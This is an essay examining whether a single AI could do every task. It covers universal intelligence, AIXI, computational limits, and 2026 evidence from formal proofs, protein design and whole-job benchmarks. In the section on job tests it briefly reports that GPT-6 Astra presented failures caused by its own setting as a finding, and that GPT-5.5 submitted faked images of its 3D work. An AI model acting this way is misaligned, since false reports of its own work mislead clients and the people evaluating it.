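- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
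- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so that their weights were 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other would score 0.1125. An agent with an expected reward of 0.4 in the simpler one and the maximum of 1.0 in the other would score about 0.081, less than the agent that earns nothing in one of the environments.

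Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

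Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score and called it AIXI. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) presents AIXI as combining the standard theory of rational choice with Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start. After each observation, it updates the weights by the rules of probability, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Because AIXI plans with the same weights that the measure uses, no other agent can score higher on average.

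AIXI can still do worse than another agent in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will have learned to say "yes", but a player who says "yes" to that note gets shot. Somebody too slow to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. AIXI would presumably say "yes", because the evidence so far favors that answer.

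Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks. A more specialised learning algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but as the tests become broader, AIXI must eventually outperform it if it has received the same training data. The comparison has to be with a learning algorithm because AIXI begins with no training.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute what it does. To find the complexity of an environment, a program would have to know which shorter programs eventually produce an answer and which run for ever. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. The diagonal argument gives another reason. Solomonoff's method learns every computable sequence, but if it were a program, the diagonal construction would produce a computable sequence that it never learned, which is a contradiction. *Solomonoff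 Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents Solomonoff's approach as an attempt to satisfy two plausible requirements about computability, and uses a generalised form of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails.

Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues report that brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the universal intelligence measure is only a theoretical definition and is not suitable for testing real agents directly. It also averages over all computable worlds, which may not be the right standard for an AI that has to be useful in this one.

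### Limits outside mathematics

AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Genewein and colleagues list the limits that a real superintelligence would face, starting with physical ones. No signal travels faster than light, so if a cable along the Earth's surface linked two copies of a model on opposite sides of the planet, a message and its reply would take at least 0.13 seconds in total. Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a limited amount of information.

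Other limits are physical. When a simulation isn't precise enough, somebody has to run the experiment, which can go only as fast as the living things or economies being studied change. To observe how a treatment in infancy affects people at forty, researchers have to wait forty years. Building things also takes time and energy. Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system such as the weather.

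Some problems are well defined but require too much computation to solve. A driver with 20 stops on a round trip has about 60 quadrillion possible routes, and each additional stop multiplies that number. Goldfeder and colleagues cite similar results for planning, where the general problem quickly becomes intractable in the worst case. But delivery firms don't need the perfect route, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than the worst case would require.

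The limits of logic are the strictest. Besides the halting problem, they include Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. According to Legg, very powerful prediction algorithms exist, but mathematical analysis of them runs into incompleteness beyond a moderate level of complexity. A system might therefore be an excellent predictor without anybody being able to prove it.

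Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular useful task, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Curing ageing would break no known law of computation, but it might depend on facts that take decades to observe. The limits also apply to human organisations, so they matter less for a definition that compares AI with people than for one that requires success at every task.

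### Tasks for which one has to be human

Legal status also puts some tasks, such as jury service and voting, out of an AI's reach. American federal law requires jurors to be citizens who are at least 18 years old, so an AI could not serve on a jury even if it weighed evidence better than any human jury. If Congress changed the law, the same AI could become eligible with no change in its abilities.

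In other cases, people care who does the task. A motorcycle can cover a marathon course faster than any runner, but spectators still watch runners. When someone is in hospital, a visit from a friend is valuable partly because it is from a friend. Psychotherapy is harder to classify because some patients might benefit less from the same words if they knew a machine had produced them. The therapist's identity could therefore affect the result as well as its perceived value.

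A definition of superintelligence should probably exclude tasks that depend only on status, such as serving on a jury. Otherwise, no AI could qualify in a country that requires human jurors, however capable it was. The definition should include therapy, because an AI could succeed or fail at helping the patient. An economist asking what work will remain for people should consider all of these tasks.

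### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists (The Decoder, 2025, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, at which he said "We suck". Human brains don't have enough memory or speed to search through the possible moves, and computers beat us easily.

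Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it impressive that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

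LeCun and his co-authors replied in a 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues that they had not confused the two ideas, and that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we don't notice this because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

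LeCun's side shows that people are a poor standard for universality, and that an AI could match us at everything we do without being able to do every possible task. This doesn't prevent a single system from doing everything people do. If human abilities cover only a small part of the possible tasks, the system only has to cover that part.

Hassabis establishes less than his wording suggests. The diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He can fairly claim that for each computable sequence some program predicts it, and that a general architecture with enough memory could run that program. But this doesn't show that the architecture could find the program from examples. An ordinary laptop is also roughly a Turing machine, so that property alone doesn't make a system generally intelligent.

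They disagree less in practice than their language suggests, since both accept that finite systems have to specialise somewhat. They dispute how wide a range of abilities deserves to be called "general", which no theorem can settle.

### What "any task" can still mean

An any-task system is a single AI system that could perform every task of interest without help. Such a system is possible only if "tasks of interest" means tasks that people want done for the sake of the result, within the limits of physics and the available information. The definition must also require virtually every such task rather than every one, and the standard must be what people or organisations can achieve.

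Even then, the AI can't always outperform people. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could at best draw against one. Nobody can guess fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average. The AI should therefore only have to match people at tasks they already do as well as possible, and exceed them where there is room for improvement.

Somebody also has to decide which tasks matter. Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the universal measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict list of these tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The alternative is to weight every task by how likely people are to care about it. Weights suit an open-ended future better than a list does, because people keep inventing tasks. No list drawn up in 1900 would have included writing software. A system that could do everything people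 wanted today might fall short in ten years unless it could learn new tasks as they appeared.

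## How much can AI systems do without help today?

By late 2026, mathematicians had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet none of six leading models met one small research organisation's standard for its everyday work. People, software and other AI systems helped with the famous results in different ways, so whether an AI produced a result "alone" depends on which kinds of help count.

### What "alone" could exclude

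Five kinds of help come up repeatedly. The table gives an example of each from drug development and indicates whether the same help would count against a human scientist.

| Kind of help | Example | Would it count against a human scientist? |
|---|---|---|
| Human direction | A researcher tells the AI which disease to work on and which approach to try | Rarely, since most scientists have a boss |
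| Human checking | A chemist looks over each molecule before anyone makes it | No, colleagues check each other's work |
| Tools | The AI runs a chemistry simulation | No |
| Specialised models | A model that can only predict protein shapes supplies the shape of the target | No, it would count as a tool |
| Other copies of the same model | A second copy looks for mistakes in the first copy's plan | No human equivalent; colleagues come closest |

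A rule against all five would disqualify almost everything, human work included.

A person can direct an AI a little, by choosing the problem, or more, by also supplying a plan or correcting the AI as it works. The amount of help a person gives by checking also varies. If a person only confirms a proof that the AI wrote, the AI did the work, but a person who picks out the only good proof from a hundred attempts did part of it.

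Suppose a firm asks an agent to translate a 300-page manual from German into Japanese. The agent divides the chapters among twenty copies of itself, the copies look up technical terms online, and an engineer who reads both languages then corrects two pages. The agent worked unaided in the sense that no person helped during the translation. But a customer who hoped to print the manual without hiring an engineer would count the corrections as help. The result also shows little about what a single instance can do.

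How much a model can do without help can also depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports two results for the same OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard testing software, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. One could count the adapter as help, or say that the standard software handicaps the model by withholding its earlier reasoning. A neutral setup would be hard to find, because a model can't play at all without some software to pass it the game.

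### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's family of general-purpose models. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

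Alpöge's direction mattered a great deal. By his account, he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work towards a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then went well beyond him, in parts of number theory that he says he has not mastered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report of months of repeated, expert-guided work. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the route without him, or whether he could have finished the work without Claude.

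The same *Quanta* report contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. With a single prompt, a person still chooses the problem, but the model chooses the method. AI systems therefore don't always need heavy guidance to do mathematics, although it may have been necessary for this proof.

Checking the proof took both people and machines. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but someone has to judge whether the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted that question eight days earlier, along with three others: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean community certified the proof the day after its release. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,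 describes a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checking program found no errors. He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the outside check also had help from Claude, but anyone can repeat it with his published scripts.

All of this took place after the proof was finished and added nothing to it, but Lean may have helped earlier. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes Lean while still looking for a proof, and seems to use the partial results to test its ideas. A mathematician who wants to understand the argument now needs help. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Rubinstein used three companies' AI systems to draft a 265-page guide that still leaves thirteen steps unproved.

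### Fermat's Last Theorem, with and without a researcher

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer could check. Dozens of Claude agents had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, following a simplified form of Wiles's argument. The task was more like translation than discovery, because the mathematics was already known.

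One researcher, Tianyi Peng, oversaw the work. His only mathematical input was occasional remarks about priorities, such as that one construction "sounds high priority". But Claude also had help from software. Its early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed for this kind of work. Prove2Me keeps a map of which statements depend on which, so an agent can see what still needs a proof.

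Anthropic then tried to remove both the researcher and the platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with nobody steering them. They used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model generates), and their proof was a seventh as long. Instead of Prove2Me, they had general-purpose tools, including a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

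The agents still received a good deal before they started:

- a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and the definitions that the statements use
- 47 lemmas, or smaller results, that Claude had already proved in the September run
- a hierarchy of one lead agent and 999 helpers

The software also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. Anthropic's engineers had given every agent its own virtual machine, because when about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

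So the rerun was only partly unaided. No person intervened in the mathematics while it was under way, but the system started with 59 good milestones, and choosing those is a large part of planning a proof. The rerun also used a newer model and many more agents than in September, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model's ability to organise itself.

The rerun is the closest real counterpart so far to case B, the million coordinated copies of an expert-level model. The hierarchy may have mattered, since Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as equals. A thousand copies working for 28.7 hours add up to more than three years of running time for one agent. Whether a single AI did the job depends on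 whether all the copies count as one system.

### GPT-6's proteins

Biologists often want a protein that sticks to a particular target, either to block it or to carry a drug to it. They usually design these "binders" with specialised models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets.

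The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes without any biology model. For one target, it proposed ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would support the fit. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences, the chains of building blocks that should fold into those shapes, and helped choose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava took part in the laboratory work.

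Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The 10.9% is also hard to credit to GPT-6.2 alone, because the specialised models had already removed candidates that looked weak.

The second round of tests involved designing new sequences for parts of existing antibodies. Of the redesigned nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of 182 (70%) showed binding, as did 179 of 272 antibody fragments (66%). These rates are much higher than in the first round, presumably because redesigning a protein that already binds is easier than inventing one. In a purely computational test, 43.7% of designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the criteria for shape, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored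 slightly below RFdiffusion. The need for specialised models may therefore be temporary, at least for designing shapes, but computational checks of shape can't replace laboratory tests.

It also matters who operates the specialised models. If GPT-6.2 chose them, ran them and interpreted their output, they would seem like a chemist's instruments. If people entered the shapes and collected the results, the people and the specialised models would be doing part of the design work. People still have to mix the samples and measure the binding, unless the laboratory is fully automated.

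### Tests on whole jobs

Famous cases are weak evidence of how often an AI would succeed at ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

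A score of 65% means that the AI's output met 65% of the grading criteria, not that the AI completed 65% of the tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains this scoring in its account of an October round, in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. Epoch could hand a task over completely only if the score were 100%.

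The errors in that round were often ones of judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, when its own limit had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but crammed too much into its chart. Epoch had by then removed a more basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch had also partly automated that step in its own daily work.

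Epoch is one small organisation whose staff study AI for a living. The Remote Labor Index covers much more varied work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, among them architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. People compare each AI submission with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), gives the results up to July 2026:

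| System | Projects that a client would accept |
|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, but Fable 5 still failed more than four in five projects. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so today's best models would probably score higher than the July figures.

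Like the other July systems, Fable 5 had help from a critic agent, which opened the worker agent's files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for the other models, because it costs more to run. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects. If it had failed all of the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still the highest.

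The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The automated judges ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its work, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Hong reports a similar weakness in Epoch's study, where the AI models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious obstacle to working alone, because a system that can't tell good work from bad can't determine when to try again or ask for help.

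### Task length and AI research

Another way to measure an AI's independence is by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon" by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then finding the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually half the time. At that rate, a model with a four-hour time horizon would fail about half of the tasks that take people four hours, though the model itself may take much more or much less time. According to Anthropic, frontier models can now complete software tasks in METR's evaluations that would take a person hours, overcoming obstacles without help.

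Time horizons are hard to apply outside software. They are based on the idea that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds in programming, but 新智元 reports that it did not hold across the wider range of projects in the Remote Labor Index. An AI may be better suited to a long, repetitive job than to designing a logo that takes a person an hour.

Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, so "led" does not mean that Claude worked without human direction or checking. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and AI judges marked the freelance projects generously, so there is reason for some scepticism about the 26% figure. However, a steady bias would not by itself explain so steep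 a rise.

Even a figure of 100% would not make Claude a "recursive AI" as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because a recursive AI needs no human input. A system that led every project would still not qualify if it needed a person to catch one serious mistake a month.

### Uneven ability

The AGI score by Hendrycks and colleagues measures breadth more directly than any of these tests, and GPT-5 reached 57% on it in 2025. At about the same time, the best system on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of the projects. These results are compatible because a job usually needs several abilities together, and the weakest can ruin the work. If a project has five independent stages and an AI gets each one right 80% of the time, it will get all five right only about a third of the time.

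Memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero, still seems to be a weak point. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that AI struggles to improve with experience on a new benchmark based on a complex board game. An AI with this weakness may need constant supervision, as a clever employee would if he forgot each day's lessons overnight.

The leading models also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares them on Epoch's index, where GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and materials science. It found the same pattern in the later GPT-6.2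 Astra, which came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Someone who wanted the best available AI for every task would therefore need more than one model.

These differences are small compared with the range that each model covers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, in addition to its work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic chose which successes to report, and they don't show how often the model failed. But the work would have required several human specialists, and Anthropic did not have to train a separate model for each specialty.

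Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Even by this limited definition, he finds areas where the model falls well behind people. He adds that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder to supervise, since a reader can spot a false date more easily than a poor choice of what to investigate.

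### Work that the tests leave out

Mollick's definition excludes physical work and dealing with other people. He points out that it also excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. The tests leave out much the same work. Every project in the Remote Labor Index came from an online freelancing platform, so none required anyone to lift a patient, wire a house or calm an angry customer in person. Epoch's tasks are office work. Anthropic mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but that is still far short of a robot that can work unattended in an unfamiliar kitchen.

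Benchmarks cover little of the work people do, even at a desk. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to a standard list of American occupations and their tasks. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations. They cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor, which has a benchmark of its own, counts only public agent benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, leaving out private tests and older, solved ones. These benchmarks can't show whether AI would succeed or fail at the tasks they don't cover.

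Some benchmark designers deliberately leave out some kinds of work. Kan and colleagues excluded government and real estate because they wanted to follow the fields where the best models would matter most. That is sensible for tracking the frontier, but a high score on their benchmark can't establish that a system does "virtually all" tasks.

### How much breadth, and how much independence?

One general-purpose model can now contribute to number theory, electronics, software and law, so the evidence for breadth is strong if the standard is useful work on a computer. The evidence is much weaker at a professional standard, since Epoch's employees rejected every task and clients would have rejected most of the freelance projects. These tests provide almost no evidence either way about physical and personal work.

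How independently an AI system can work seems to depend less on how difficult the task is than on how easily something other than a person can check the result. A thousand agents were able to work on Fermat's Last Theorem for more than a day without a mathematician because Lean, a proof checker, rejected every faulty step. No comparable program can detect that a chart is cluttered or that an agent has mistaken a flaw in its experiment for a discovery. Models with better judgement could remove that difference, and Epoch has already handed part of one task over to AI. For now, AI systems can work alone for longest on tasks where people have already stated exactly what would count as success.

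## Why might one general system come to do everything?

Today's leading models can work in many fields, but they rarely reach a professional standard without help. There are five main arguments for expecting a single system to go further: skills carry over from one task to another, intelligence may have a simple core, systems that act may outcompete passive tools, one system avoids the work of coordinating many, and AI may learn to improve itself. Only the arguments from a simple core and from self-improvement could justify expecting a system that can do every task. The other three support only a system that is broad, independent or closely integrated.

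### Skills that carry over

The argument from transfer has two premises. The first is that learning one task often helps with others. The second is that methods that improve with more computing power eventually outperform methods that depend on human knowledge of a particular task. If both are true, a developer does best to use its computing power on one large model, which will in time overtake the specialists in every field. The computer scientist Rich Sutton called the second premise the "bitter lesson" because researchers had often built their own expertise into programs, only for simpler methods that used more computation to perform better.

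The forum essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* describes the same pattern in products. A company announces a specialised AI that beats the leading models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and a few months later the next general model overtakes it. The essay gives no figures for how often this happens.

Genewein and colleagues agree that scale matters, but point out that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess. Chess programs are strong because they examine only a small share of the possible moves. Built-in assumptions about which options to examine save a lot of computation, but they can also limit what a system can do, even with more computing power.

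*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a version of the transfer argument for ideal conditions. It defines the excess loss of a model θ on a task *t*, which in simplified notation is

Δ<sub>*t*</sub>(θ) = *L*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ) − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>(*Y* | *C*, *W*).

Here *L*<sub>*t*</sub>(θ) is the lowest average prediction error that the model's internal representation allows. *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the unavoidable error, which remains because the next token *Y* is uncertain even given the context *C* and the state of the world *W*. If a general model has no excess loss over the whole mix of tasks, it has none on any single task, so no specialist can beat it. A specialist may ignore distinctions that its task doesn't need. For example, a model that only predicts the prices of medicines could treat two equally expensive drugs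 as identical, and would then do badly at predicting their side effects.

The theorem assumes a perfect general model and does not show that a real model of limited size can become one. Even the perfect model only matches each specialist on the specialist's own task.

### The informatics olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised model with a later general one at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI made the specialised model, o1-ioi, by training o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming, and engineers designed a procedure for choosing its answers. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Software ran them on test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted the best candidates. The system entered the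 2024 contest under the same rules as the students, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the elaborate procedure. Researchers collected 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600.

| System | How the answers were chosen | Submissions per problem | Score |
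|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | Engineers' procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation spent | 50 | 395.64 |

During training, o3 developed its own way of checking its code. It often wrote a slow, simple program and compared the output with that of its faster one. This check did part of what a procedure designed by hand by engineers had done for o1-ioi.

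The general model clearly won, but the comparison is a poor test of specialisation because OpenAI did not compare o3 with a specialised version of o3. OpenAI also ran o3 after the event, with more training and fresher data, although the data ended before the contest and a search found no leaked problems. Specialisation did help o1 a great deal. Its rating on the contest site Codeforces rose from 1673 to 1807 with further training on code, and to 2214 with the full selection procedure. An early version of o3 reached 2724, a larger gain over o1 than specialisation had brought, but a specialist built from o3 might have done better still.

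Hand-designed selection can still make up for a weaker model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* to bring the general model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems.

### General and specialised models in 2026

Most of the recent comparisons favour general models. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a general science model with a specialised biology model trained on the same biological information. The general model scored 78.14 at predicting the fluorescence of proteins, and the specialist scored 2.57. However, the general model was also larger, and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language, so the gap can't be credited to breadth alone. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experimental evidence, the 24 general models averaged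 37.3% and the four science specialists 25.0%, but these models also differed in size and training.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between models of the same size. UltraMedical, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra medical training, did worse than the general version on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The extra training seems to have made the model rely too heavily on the parts of the network that respond to jargon.

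Small models that make routine office decisions are an exception. In *Verdict* (2026), two small models trained on such decisions scored 91.0 and 93.5 at judging whether a message needed a reply. On a separate benchmark of workflow decisions, a general version of one of them, which had never seen the workflows, scored 0.358, below the 0.470 scored by a rule that ignored the input. But another general model, Jev, scored about 0.73 without having seen the workflows either, so generality itself did not cause the low score.

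*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, explains why specialized language models tend to lose their advantage over general ones. Researchers built a model for texts about armed conflict when the best general model, BERT, had trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. The newer ModernBERT trained on 2 trillion, including a great deal of text about conflict. The guide recommends fine-tuning the latest general model, which means training it further on examples of the task. According to the guide, a few fields will probably still need their own models.

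A good approach, then, is usually to combine a broad model with material from the relevant field. This strongly supports broad systems but gives weaker support to an any-task system, because some fields have little material to add and a general model may still need a specialist's help, as GPT-6.2 did with its protein sequences.

### One algorithm that can learn any job

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, does not expect today's language models to become superintelligent, however far developers scale them. His argument for a general system starts from the human brain:

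1. One brain design, without modification, can learn to farm, do science, build rockets and run companies.
2. The design is fairly simple. It has to fit in the genome, and the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times.
3. Researchers can discover an algorithm that does the same things and run it on a computer.

He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that one AI design built on it could learn any job.

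Byrnes expects future AI to learn new tasks by itself, as people do. A person can sit down at the controls of an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and improve within hours, and he thinks the AI would do the same, without anyone first doing research to adapt it. Many economists would expect people to do that research, and many who expect language models to become superintelligent would expect other AIs to do it. Byrnes thinks that even an AI that knew nothing about cryptocurrency would understand it better than any human expert after a day of reading and experiments.

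His estimates are extreme. He guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about one consumer gaming graphics card. Once the new approach had produced anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take a further 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. This advance would not depend on AI improving itself.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He adds that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Byrnes expects language models to remain research aids, much like search engines. Their recent results in mathematics make that limit less plausible, though they don't show that a language model could run a company.

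The economist Robin Hanson holds nearly the opposite view of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he describes it as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. In his view, most innovation consists of many small improvements, and even big ideas usually need many small ones to work. He gives the example of insects, whose intelligence lies largely in handling many small, messy problems robustly. He also thought at the time that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks far too long, but his view of intelligence could still be right.

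Byrnes thinks the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people suggests that general intelligence did not need many new parts. Hanson instead reads the research as showing that several modest changes to the brain made language and cultural evolution possible. He argues that much of what people can do comes from tools and knowledge that millions of others built up, so a newborn brain is weak evidence for a simple core that can do everything. He told AI Impacts that he would reconsider if someone found important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains, or single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance.

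The history of language models mostly supports Hanson's view. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes that add up. In a July 2026 note, Byrnes replies that this account is somewhat misleading, and that any truth in it comes from features of language models that a brain-like AI would not share, such as their dependence on huge amounts of data. His reply is consistent, but it leaves his theory with little evidence apart from the brain.

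If Byrnes is right, his argument extends to every job that people can learn, but it establishes only that one *design* can learn any of them. None of the eight billion human brains has learned every job. The AI equivalent might be a million copies that each learn a different trade, which is closer to case B, the workforce of identical models, than to case A, the single model that outdoes every expert.

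### Tools and agents

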